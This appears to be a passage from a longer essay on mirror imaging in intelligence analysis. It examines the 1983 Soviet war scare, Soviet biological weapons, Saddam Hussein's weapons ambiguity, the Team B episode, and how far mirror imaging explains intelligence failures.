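In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide watch for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The fullest American review of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. According to the review, KGB headquarters told its officers in NATO countries in February 1983 that an attack might follow seven to ten days after Western leaders made a preliminary decision. The officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

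None of the London officers assigned to RYAN believed an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the London office sent alarming reports because headquarters kept demanding material. The KGB also had a computer model that compared the two sides' strength. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, write that it weighed 40,000 factors and put Soviet power in 1984 at 45 per cent of American power.

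Some of the apparent signs of war that autumn had obvious explanations in Washington. Coded messages between Washington and London increased in late October because the United States had invaded Grenada, a former British colony. American bases tightened security because bombers had just killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. An intelligence service looking for preparations for war could easily have counted both changes as evidence.

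Then, in early November, NATO held Able Archer, its yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was a headquarters exercise, but that year's used new message formats and moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert. The Soviet military flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded most other flights for a week, and took nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The United States later learned from signals intelligence that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had been preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for American air forces in Europe during the exercise, reported this in a 1989 letter, which the State Department printed in an official history in 2021.

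Perroots had seen the first reports of an alert in East Germany and advised against raising American readiness in response. He wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the rest. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that campaigns for the release of government records, reported that the department deleted 15 pages about Able Archer from the history, including his letter.

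### How real was the scare?

In two 1984 estimates, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and dismissed much of the Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The analysts argued that a government expecting a NATO attack would have alerted more than a few air units.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that conclusion far too confident. Analysts hadn't specified in the estimates what Soviet defensive preparations would look like, so they couldn't infer much from not seeing any. American intelligence also knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack, but said the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge".

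Jones and colleagues, who argue that the scare was real, quote the panel's statement about genuine worry but leave out the qualification. They also present its remark about a "grave error" of mirror imaging as a verdict on the 1984 analysts. The panel was actually warning Americans not to assume that the next Soviet leaders would know the United States wasn't going to start a world war.

Miles (2021) makes the most thorough sceptical case in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, using archives from the Soviet Union's former allies that the panel couldn't have seen. East Germany's defence minister briefed his leader on Able Archer without alarm, and a Czechoslovak intelligence report covered it in little more than a page. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack. One explained that they listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a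 real order. Miles also thinks RYAN had little influence. A month before the exercise, a senior KGB officer told the East Germans that the main decisions about the project had yet to be made, and East Germany's own spy chief called it a "burdensome waste of time".

These are good reasons to doubt that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for an attack, but they are weaker evidence about the months before and after it. Retired generals may not want to admit they were frightened, some Soviet records remain closed, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill and may have discussed the matter only at his bedside. An article written for the Soviet General Staff in February 1984, which the National Security Archive quotes, complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparation for large-scale aggression. The complaint may have been sincere, or it may have been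 meant to justify a bigger budget.

In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, judged that Soviet leaders were very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years, but not very nervous about an immediate clash. His may have been the most accurate assessment. On present evidence, it fits both the calm briefings in East Berlin and the search for signs of a surprise attack. It doesn't explain the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations, which would have been dangerous whatever Soviet leaders believed.

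### Propaganda, paranoia or fear

The analysts had good reason to suspect propaganda. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, and Moscow was trying to frighten the public there into opposing them. According to Miles, a senior Kremlin adviser later admitted that "we scared our own people". So the analysts' dismissal of Soviet fear doesn't by itself prove mirror imaging.

Stronger evidence comes from a joint Pentagon and CIA study of the nuclear balance, finished just after Able Archer and published by the National Security Archive (2013). The study admitted that American analysts had paid little attention to what the Soviets considered important, and had implicitly assumed that Soviet assessments were "similar to our own". The analysts also didn't know what would convince Moscow that an American strike was imminent.

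Reagan's own view is harder to establish. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate the West, and that the United States should ignore them in either case. But on 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended it. He still saw no grounds for their fear, though, and went on to ask what they had that anyone would want.

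Soviet leaders had some grounds to fear an American attack. In 1980 the Carter administration adopted a nuclear strategy that included striking the Soviet leadership, and officials deliberately let this become known. The new Pershing II missiles would give Moscow very little warning. Americans thought of both as ways to deter a Soviet attack, but a Soviet planner would have noticed that they would also be useful for starting a war.

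The 1990 panel wanted analysts to give figures for how likely each explanation of Soviet behaviour was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose the analysts had put the chance that the Soviets were really afraid at only 10 per cent. Suppose also that toning down an exercise would do 1 point of harm if the Soviets weren't afraid, and that carrying on as planned would provoke them and do 100 points of harm if they were. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for toning it down and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for carrying on. With these harm figures, toning it down is better if the chance of real fear is above about 1 per cent. The analysts could have been right that the scare was mostly propaganda and still have advised Reagan poorly by leaving out the possibility that the fear was real.

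British intelligence took that possibility more seriously. The JIC had created a senior post for early warning after the Falklands War, and according to Engelsberg Ideas, its holder played a key part in spotting the Soviet overreaction to Able Archer.

### Projection in Moscow

Soviet planners were probably mirror imaging too. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board notes that Warsaw Pact exercises always showed NATO launching a surprise attack under cover of a large training manoeuvre, and that Soviet war plans had long included the same trick against NATO. The Soviet Union had also used exercises to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia. Officers who knew their own side would hide an attack this way had reason to suspect NATO of planning the same.

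The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clearer example. President Nixon renounced such weapons in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites, and found that the American programme had been shut down.

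Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons before Moscow had promised anything in return must have seemed strange to people who thought them valuable. Alibek's colleagues knew from their own work that a country could sign the convention and secretly break it. They assumed Washington was as dishonest as their own government, whereas the Americans of 1950 had expected Beijing to see their good intentions.

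Projection only partly explains the Soviet belief in a secret American biological programme. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that such a programme continued. If he was right, American deception caused some of the Soviet suspicion. The belief also suited officials whose budgets depended on having a rival, but Alibek's surprise in 1991 suggests that at least some of them sincerely held it.

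### Saddam Hussein's two audiences

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, largely because they believed Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a nuclear programme. He had destroyed nearly all his chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but in secret and without keeping records that could satisfy UN inspectors. For years his officials obstructed the inspectors, and Iraq stayed under ruinous sanctions. Officials in Washington naturally wondered why he would endure the sanctions rather than cooperate if he had nothing to hide.

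The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded in its 2004 final report that Saddam had been thinking mainly of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had helped save Iraq from defeat in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. He wanted to satisfy the UN enough to end the sanctions while leaving Iran unsure what weapons he still had. Saddam told an FBI interviewer in June 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do if he kept inspectors out.

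American officials knew how dangerous their own country was to Saddam and expected him to see it as his main threat. But he did not consider the United States a natural enemy like Iran. He doubted that American forces would march on Baghdad, and expected at most something like the four days of bombing he had survived in 1998.

Saddam Hussein's evasiveness was weaker evidence of hidden weapons if fear of Iran could also explain it. Suppose a ruler with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors nine times in ten, and an analyst thinks a ruler without them would do so only twice in ten. Starting from even odds, obstruction raises the chance of hidden weapons to 82 per cent. If fear of Iran would make a ruler without hidden weapons obstruct inspectors eight times in ten, the chance rises only to 53 per cent.

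Saddam made a similar mistake about the Americans. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it wrote its final report, argued in a 2011 article with the political scientist Stephen Dyson that Saddam thought the CIA was enormously powerful, assumed it knew he had no weapons of mass destruction, and so took the accusations for a pretext. If that was his view, he had little reason to think more evidence would change American minds, and he could hope to keep Iran unsure whether he had the weapons without misleading Washington.

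Saddam Hussein's own generals knew less than he imagined the CIA knew. The Iraq Survey Group found that he surprised the generals a few months before the invasion by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

Much of this depends on what Saddam and his officials said as prisoners, when they had reason to make their conduct sound sensible. The group found no written plan for reviving the weapons programmes, although it concluded that Saddam wanted to revive them once sanctions ended. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that the ambiguity was a deliberate strategy. She argues that Iraqi leaders feared the consequences of admitting past cheating and struggled to make their own subordinates cooperate with inspectors. If she is right, even an analyst who understood Saddam's fear of Iran would have misread much of the obstruction.

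By late 2002 the Iraqi regime was trying harder to comply, but even this looked suspicious. In his speech to the UN in February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played a recording of one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, and presented it as concealment. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study of interviews and captured records, later concluded that the officers had been trying to clear away traces of the old programme so that inspectors would find nothing to object to.

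## The opposite error: treating a rival as wholly unlike us

In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B accused American intelligence of having mirror imaged the Soviet Union for more than a decade. The panel argued that analysts had assumed Soviet leaders shared American ideas about nuclear war, and so had missed that Moscow was preparing to fight and win one. Team B was right that the Soviet Union wanted to get ahead of the United States, but it was mostly wrong about the reason, and its main forecasts were too high.

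Team B came close to the opposite error, which is to assume that a rival is so alien or hostile that ordinary motives don't influence it. Its members described Soviet leaders as patient men who avoided fights they might lose, but gave little weight to the possibility that these leaders were also frightened or short of money.

### The charge against the analysts

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought intelligence estimates had underrated Soviet weapons programmes, and it persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let three groups of outsiders review the secret data. Two of them dealt with technical questions. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, dealt with Soviet objectives and wrote CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) in at most twelve weeks.

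Pipes's group began with the analysts' sources. Satellites and listening devices revealed a lot about Soviet missiles but very little about their purpose. Nobody can interpret a missile programme without some idea of its purpose, so the analysts assumed one, usually without stating it, and they based it on American thinking. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. On that view, nuclear weapons are useful only for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making retaliation certain. A government that thinks this way can stop building once it is sure it can retaliate, and the analysts expected Moscow to do roughly that.

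The group had some good examples of mirror imaging. Analysts wrote little about Soviet civil defence in their estimates, and doubted its value for the same reasons that many Americans doubted their own. In 1969 analysts moved Soviet medium-range weapons into a separate section, explaining that the Pentagon sorted forces in much the same way. But a Soviet general planning a war in Europe had no reason to consider those weapons secondary.

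Pipes made the argument public in 1977 in an essay in *Commentary*, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of some 20 million people in the Second World War. He wrote that Soviet doctrine held that the better-prepared side "could win and emerge a viable society", in a passage quoted in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

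### Which criticisms held

The analysts had certainly underestimated the Soviet build-up of the 1960s. In 1964 they saw no reason to believe that Moscow wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles, but by 1968 they forecast that it would soon have more. They had also put Soviet military spending at about half its true level, an error the intelligence agencies were already correcting when Team B wrote.

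The best later evidence about Soviet aims comes from John Hines, a former American army officer who interviewed retired Soviet generals, officials and weapons designers, mostly in Moscow, from 1990. He led a study for the Pentagon based on the interviews, and compared them with the American estimates in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). Former officials told him that the Soviet Union had been trying to gain superiority, and Hines concluded that it would probably have kept building even if the Americans had stopped. On both points Team B had been closer to the truth than analysts who expected Moscow to settle for parity.

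Team B was also right that the estimates hardly discussed what Soviet leaders wanted. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the 1976 estimate's treatment of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful", and attributed this partly to the preferences of the estimate's senior readers.

The senators were much harder on how the board had chosen Pipes's group. All its members already considered the Soviet threat more serious than the analysts did, so the committee called the outcome "predetermined". The committee declined to say who had been right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate, and he had a point. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who also defended Team B, proposed judging each side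 by how well it predicted and explained events, which is a fair standard, though Team B does badly by it.

### Did Soviet leaders think they could win?

According to Hines, Soviet leaders sought superiority mainly to feel safe. They thought a more accurate missile or a larger arsenal could upset the nuclear balance at any time, so they could be secure only by being ahead. The informed military leadership considered victory in a nuclear war unattainable "in any meaningful sense".

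Burr and Savranskaya, who published the Pentagon study at the National Security Archive, point to a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. They also point to a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to know whether this was "definitely an exercise". In 1976, Team B saw no reason why Soviet civil defence could not hold casualties to an acceptable level. The panel understood the Soviet goal to be fewer than 10 million.

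Team B also wrote that insecurity mattered much less to Russians than Americans supposed. Yet nearly all of Hines's Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One of their reasons was that American missile silos stood close together and had little overhead protection, which suggested that the missiles were meant to be fired before they could be hit. Team B had counted more than 700 hardened Soviet facilities, many of them command posts, and taken them as evidence that Moscow meant to fight a nuclear war. Each inference is defensible on its own, but between them the two sides took both weak and strong protection as signs of aggression.

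The interviews have weaknesses. Retired officers like to sound sensible, memories fade, and Hines couldn't access the relevant archives for the years after 1963. But he found that the interviews largely agreed with lectures given at the Soviet General Staff's academy in the 1970s, which an Afghan officer had copied and passed to the Americans.

As Pipes said, Soviet military writers did maintain that their side could win a nuclear war, and Hines lists several Soviet studies whose more pessimistic conclusions the authorities suppressed. Team B's mistake was to assume that the leaders believed this doctrine. It reasoned that Communist rulers couldn't tell their officials anything very different from what they meant, because the officials would take it as an instruction. According to Burr and Savranskaya, official ideology insisted that the country could survive a nuclear war, but nobody in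 the leadership believed it.

The panel also had a rule that milder statements by Soviet leaders to Westerners were attempts to influence foreign opinion. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that Brezhnev publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", but anyone following this rule would have learned nothing from his statement. The analysts who misjudged India and Hamas believed the reassurances and discounted the threats. Team B did the reverse, but had no better reason to think its rule worked.

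### The forecasts

Team B made several forecasts that are specific enough to check.

| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | About 235 in service in 1984 |
| The civilian economy would not constrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Growth in military spending slowed from about 1976 |
| The SS-16 mobile missile would go ahead and gain multiple warheads | Moscow agreed to give it up in the SALT II treaty of 1979 |
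| The Soviets might already have working systems for finding submarines without using sound | No such system has come to light |
| A possible short-term threat would peak in about 1980 to 1983 | Moscow invaded Afghanistan in 1979 but did not attack the West |

The Backfire figure for 1984 comes from Anne Cahn, a former American arms control official who in 1993 compared the forecasts with the record. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1976, roughly half the earlier rate, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

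The panel's reasoning about the Backfire bomber is odd, given that the panel was criticizing mirror imaging. The question was whether the Soviets meant to use the bomber against the United States or only against Europe, China and ships at sea. The panel acknowledged that the Soviet air force had few tankers, rarely practised refuelling and based the planes in the wrong places for attacking America. But it still argued for counting the Backfire as a strategic bomber, partly because the Americans planned to refuel their own FB-111 on the way to Soviet targets.

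The last forecast in the table is the hardest to score. Team B called the threat a possibility and said that a Western military build-up could prevent it, so its defenders can say that the American build-up that followed did so. They can also cite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although invading a neighbour to rescue a Communist government looks more like a repeat of Czechoslovakia in 1968 than a sign of new confidence about nuclear war.

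The Team B panel got some things right about the 1960s and about superiority. Raymond Garthoff therefore went too far when he wrote, according to the encyclopaedia article *Team B*, that virtually all of its criticisms proved wrong. At the other extreme, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the panel with exposing faults that persist in American assessments.

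By the time the Team B panel complained that analysts always guessed too low, the analysts had started guessing too high. The CIA reviewed its old forecasts in 1989 and found that nearly every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had predicted faster modernization of Soviet strategic forces than took place.

### "Not like us" leaves the question open

Suppose an analyst in the early 1970s has three explanations for the Soviet build-up. He sees a 60 per cent chance that Moscow thinks about nuclear weapons as Washington does, a 20 per cent chance that it believes it can win a nuclear war, and a 20 per cent chance that it fears an attack and feels safe only when it is ahead. When the Soviets pass the American total and keep building, he drops the first explanation. The other two remain equally likely, now at 50 per cent each.

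An analyst who discovers that he was mirror imaging still doesn't know what Soviet leaders think. To choose between the remaining explanations, he needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Large numbers of missiles, shelters and hardened command posts won't help him choose, because a frightened government would want them as much as a confident one. Team B collected a lot of this sort of evidence, which weighed heavily against the assumption that Moscow thought as Washington did but gave hardly any support to the panel's own view.

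Neither side took seriously enough the possibility that the Soviet arms industry was driving missile production. Team B expected Soviet strategic forces to follow "almost exclusively" from the political leaders' view of what the weapons were good for. Hines's interviewees described an industry that delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, including different missiles for the same purpose, and resisted cuts because they would eliminate jobs. If they were right, analysts were wrong to look for a strategy that required so many missiles. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't entirely persuaded, and some of the officers who blamed industry had fought it for years. But the interviews are at least a reason to be wary of the rational-actor assumption, which the analysts and their critics shared.

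Once the assumption that a rival is like us has failed, the easiest replacement is to assume the worst. Kent, one of the experts who briefed Team B, had explained the appeal twelve years earlier: nobody can accuse a worst-case analyst of complacency, and congressional investigators will find little to blame him for. Team B's instructions also favored the worst case, since its job was to see whether the data would support a more threatening picture, and data this ambiguous nearly always will.

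In his separate comments on the Senate report, Gary Hart accepted that worst-case analysis has value but didn't want it to replace a judgement of what was likely. The distinction affects policy. A president who is told there is a 10 per cent chance that Moscow thinks it can win may sensibly spend money to make sure it can't. If he is told that Moscow does think so, he may also conclude that Soviet interest in arms control is a trick and that nothing he does could make Soviet leaders feel safer.

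Hines saw how this kind of argument can distort even a sceptic's work. In the early 1980s, many of his colleagues in Washington thought the Soviet army would use nuclear weapons almost casually. He tried to correct them by stressing how hard the army was preparing to fight without them. Some officials took him to mean that the Soviets were about to start a conventional war, which he didn't believe.

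### Strategic culture and its critics

Meanwhile, scholars were looking for a more careful way to study such differences. In 1977 Jack Snyder, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced the term "strategic culture" for the habits of thought about nuclear strategy that a country's officials and officers learn from one another. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, an essay by Fritz Ermarth, called for systematic comparison of the two countries' doctrines, partly to help Americans understand their own thinking.

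*Military Orientalism* (2009), by the strategy scholar Patrick Porter, makes the best-known case against explaining enemies by their culture. Western armies became enthusiastic about studying culture after setbacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Porter agreed that ignorance of it had hurt them. But he thought the enthusiasm easily turned into a belief that foreigners, especially Eastern ones, fight as their ancestors did, while Westerners act on rational calculation. In his view, people at war argue about their traditions, bend them, and copy whatever works. The Taliban, for example, banned images of living things when they ruled Afghanistan but later produced propaganda videos.

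This criticism applies to parts of Team B's report. The panel cited the maxims of Alexander Suvorov, an eighteenth-century general, to support its view of Soviet strategy in the missile age, and called militarism "deeply ingrained" in the Soviet system. Yet it recorded that Khrushchev had encouraged a debate in the early 1960s over whether nuclear weapons had made victory impossible. If Soviet leaders could seriously consider this Western view in 1962, their military tradition can't have determined what they believed about nuclear war.

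Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, defended the idea of strategic culture by arguing that culture is the context in which people choose, so it can shape a decision without dictating it. Defenders also reply that an analyst who ignores a rival's culture falls back on his own. Treating culture as context is reasonable, but it makes the idea very hard to test, because almost any decision can be consistent with it.

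Alastair Iain Johnston, an American political scientist, tested many writers' claim that Chinese civilization preferred defence and moral example to force. In *Cultural Realism* (1995) he compared classic Chinese military texts with the Ming dynasty's conduct towards the Mongols. He found a working preference for force, which Ming officials acted on more readily when they were strong. His study of Chinese culture undermined the stereotype, and the behaviour he described looked rather like power politics elsewhere.

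Snyder's original claim has also held up fairly well. American planners hoped that if they used only a few nuclear weapons, Moscow would hold back too. Snyder warned that Soviet leaders had learned different ideas about war and might not follow American rules. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet doctrine did call for a massive response to any nuclear attack. Soviet officers considered proportionate replies, but doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited for long.

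### A test for claims of difference

Snyder and Team B both said that Soviet leaders thought differently about nuclear war. A claim of this kind is sound, rather than a prejudice, if the person making it can say what the rival would do that we wouldn't, and what evidence would show the claim is wrong. Snyder's claim concerned one situation, a limited strike, and Soviet plans or testimony showing a firm commitment to restraint would have counted against it.

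Analysts can also see a difference where none exists. Team B thought it revealing that Soviet planners wanted to be ready to strike first if war looked imminent. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American nuclear war plans from the early 1960s contained the same option. The panel had compared Soviet military planning with American theories of deterrence, when it should have compared it with American war plans.

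Team B's claim that Moscow would not be content with parity passes the test, because a halt in the Soviet build-up would have refuted it, and no halt came. The claim that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war does much worse. They had usually backed down in confrontations with the United States, which was some evidence against the claim, but the panel attributed this to military weakness and expected it to end as they grew stronger. It dismissed their reassurances as propaganda. It also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed the missing submarine-detection system without anybody noticing.

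## How much failure does mirror imaging explain?

Mirror imaging contributed to several of the failures described so far, but seldom by itself, and the evidence doesn't show how often it spoils estimates in general. Anyone who treats it as a main cause of intelligence failure is relying on four premises:

1. The analysts assumed that the rival was like their own side in some respect.
2. The assumption was false.
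3. Without it, they would have judged correctly.
4. The known cases are typical.

A reviewer needs only the first three to explain one failure, but a government deciding whether to retrain all its analysts also needs to know whether cases like Cuba are typical of its estimates or are famous because they went wrong.

### What the analysts assumed

Analysts rarely write down the assumption that a rival reasons as they do, so critics tend to infer it from the forecast. But analysts can reach the same forecast for different reasons. One may predict that a rival won't attack because his own government wouldn't, another because the rival has always held back before, and a third because a spy has brought him a document indicating that it won't.

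Suppose that when an attack is coming, analysts who mirror image predict peace 95 times in 100, and those who don't still do so 80 times in 100, because attacks are hard to foresee. A reviewer who starts at even odds that the analysts mirror imaged, and learns only that their forecast was wrong, should raise his estimate to 54 per cent. To justify a much higher estimate, he needs evidence of how the analysts reasoned, such as the stated assumption in the 1983 Pentagon and CIA study that Soviet assessments were like American ones.

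Hindsight makes the charge of mirror imaging easier to believe. Davis, in the essay that Bruce reprinted, observes that once the outcome is known, critics overrate how well they would have done and underrate how ambiguous the reports were. A critic who knows that India tested a bomb can easily see which line of the BJP's manifesto mattered, but an analyst reading it in April 1998 had to decide which promises the party would keep.

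### Was the rival really different?

The difference usually lay in how a leader reasoned, but sometimes it lay in his circumstances. According to Davis, CIA analysts eventually learned that Khrushchev had feared losing power. He thought ignoring American warnings over Cuba was less dangerous to his position than refusing his generals, who wanted a crash programme or some other costly effort to narrow the American nuclear lead. Sadat was similarly convinced that he would lose power unless he risked a war to start negotiations over Sinai.

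A Western politician in that position might gamble too. If Davis is right, the assumption that Khrushchev or Sadat would act as an American would in his place could have been roughly true, and the analysts went wrong because they didn't know his situation. Better information about politics in Moscow and Cairo would then have helped them more than learning about foreign ways of thinking. This is only one account of Khrushchev's motives, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether analysts made a false assumption or lacked information.

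### Would they otherwise have been right?

The dispute over Team B showed that analysts who stop assuming a rival is like them still have to find out what it will do. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the JIC looked for three things before concluding that a country was preparing to attack: the political will, a political goal that force would achieve, and specific military preparations. It almost never had reliable, high-level intelligence on them. Mirror imaging can distort judgements about will or purpose, but analysts who avoid it still lack that intelligence.

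The rival may also be trying to mislead. In 1968 the KGB ran a widespread disinformation campaign, and preparations for the attack on Czechoslovakia began on a Sunday that was also Soviet Air Force Day, when military activity was normally light. The Politburo made its final decision only days before the invasion, so no one could have reported it much earlier. In 1973, Davis writes, Sadat's government deliberately reinforced the belief that Egypt couldn't fight until it had rebuilt its air force. An Israeli analyst who avoided mirror imaging might still have believed that.

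Expertise can also lead to misjudgments. Davis quotes a senior CIA analyst who misjudged Eastern Europe in 1989 and later saw "a nearly perfect correlation" between colleagues' depth of expertise and how long they took to understand what was happening in the streets. The experts had a sound model of how the region had worked for forty years, but it no longer fit events.

When several such causes combine, asking what share of the failure each explains makes little sense. If a surprise required both mirror imaging and deception, removing either would have prevented it, so one reviewer could truthfully call mirror imaging decisive and another could say the same of deception. If either would have been enough, deception would still have caused the surprise even if the analysts had avoided mirror imaging.

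### Leaders who don't listen

Even a correct estimate may not prevent a failure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He thought intelligence failures were inevitable, because many sources of error are dilemmas that no reform can remove. For example, an agency that issues warnings on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks, but it will also raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore it.

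Betts's argument weakens the case against analysts more than the case against mirror imaging, because leaders can mirror image too. Acheson did so publicly when he said it would be madness for China to enter the Korean War.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Princeton, studied what leaders and agencies look at when they judge a rival's intentions. In a chapter of Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), she compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She drew mainly on more than 20,000 documents and tested whether these views changed with the rival's military capabilities, military doctrine or behaviour.

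Leaders mostly judged a rival's intentions by its behaviour. Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa began to change Carter's view of Soviet intentions in 1978, and the invasion of Afghanistan completed the change. Reagan's government responded to Mikhail Gorbachev's treatment of dissidents, his signature on a missile treaty and his withdrawal from Afghanistan. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to capabilities, and often assumed that the balance of forces would decide what the rival did next. Neither group gave much weight to the rival's military doctrine.

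Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence estimates had at best a marginal effect on leaders, who preferred their own judgement. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, dismissed the military's reports on Germany, saying "I know the Germans better". Yarhi-Milo saw no evidence that intelligence reports had led any of the leaders to reconsider. That may be too strong, because she also writes that British views of Hitler began to shift in December 1938 after intelligence reports of a possible German attack in Western Europe.

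She did find mirror imaging by the agencies in all three cases, but she says it distorted their estimates of the rival's forces, and affected their view of its intentions only through those estimates. She deliberately left open whether the agencies got the intentions right. If her findings hold more widely, much of the mirror imaging in estimates does little harm, because decision-makers don't use the estimates. Leaders' own mirror imaging would matter more, and the usual reviews of analysts' work wouldn't find it.

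### Failures without successes

Nearly all the well-known cases of mirror imaging are failures, because governments hold inquiries after surprises and have little reason to investigate estimates that came true. Davis points out that they also make little fuss about pleasant surprises, such as German reunification or the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević giving in to NATO after two months of bombing. Some correct warnings also look like mistakes, because the attacker learns he has lost surprise and calls off the attack.

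A reviewer who reads only failed estimates can't tell whether those that assumed the rival was like us failed more often than those that didn't. Suppose ten of 100 estimates were wrong, and eight of those ten rested on that assumption. If 72 of the 90 correct estimates rested on it too, then 8 of the 80 estimates with the assumption were wrong, as were 2 of the 20 without it, an error rate of 10 per cent in both groups. If only 27 of the correct estimates rested on it, the error rates would be 23 per cent with the assumption and 3 per cent without.

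The JIC's review of December 1951 is valuable because it included successes. It found 33 of 36 assessments (92 per cent) right or not yet wrong, which at least suggests that the JIC wasn't constantly misreading Moscow and Beijing.

The published score can't show much more than that. "Not yet wrong" includes forecasts that nobody could score yet, and if 20 of the 33 were of that kind, the record on settled questions was 13 out of 16, or 81 per cent. Vague wording would also have raised the score. Engelsberg Ideas describes most of the JIC's strategic assessments in the Cold War as so equivocal that they would have fitted any number of events. A simple count also gives the Korean mistake the same weight as a forecast about something trivial. Above all, the score doesn't show which of the 36 assessments relied on an assumption of similarity, so nobody can use it to tell whether the assumption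 made them worse.

For two decades the JIC's regular paper on the danger of a Soviet attack on the West opened with the view that "the Russians will not deliberately initiate general war". According to Engelsberg Ideas, the 1967 version was based on no hard intelligence, only on a reading of Soviet political and military posture and of the disadvantages of such a war to the Russians. The following year the JIC reasoned in much the same way about Czechoslovakia and was wrong. If the Czechoslovakia estimate was mirror imaging, the estimate about general war probably was too, yet it stayed right until the Soviet Union collapsed.

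### The sandwich-board experiment

Some evidence that people assume too much similarity doesn't depend on famous failures. In one of four studies in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), experimenters asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student chose privately and then estimated how many others would agree to wear the sign.

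The 48 students who agreed to wear the board guessed, on average, that 62 per cent of students would agree. The 32 who refused guessed that 67 per cent would refuse. Both groups thought they were in the majority. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, the tendency of people to overestimate how many others share their choices and views.

That definition is slightly misleading. Of the students asked to wear a sign reading "Eat at Joe's", 70 per cent agreed, but those who agreed guessed that only 61 per cent would, so they underestimated how common their choice was. The experiment reliably shows that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do.

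Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the personality of one person who had agreed and one who had refused. Students who had themselves refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the person who refused. Similarly, when a rival does something an analyst would never do, an analyst who had assumed the rival was like him may decide that it has a very peculiar character. Mirror imaging could then turn into the opposite error.

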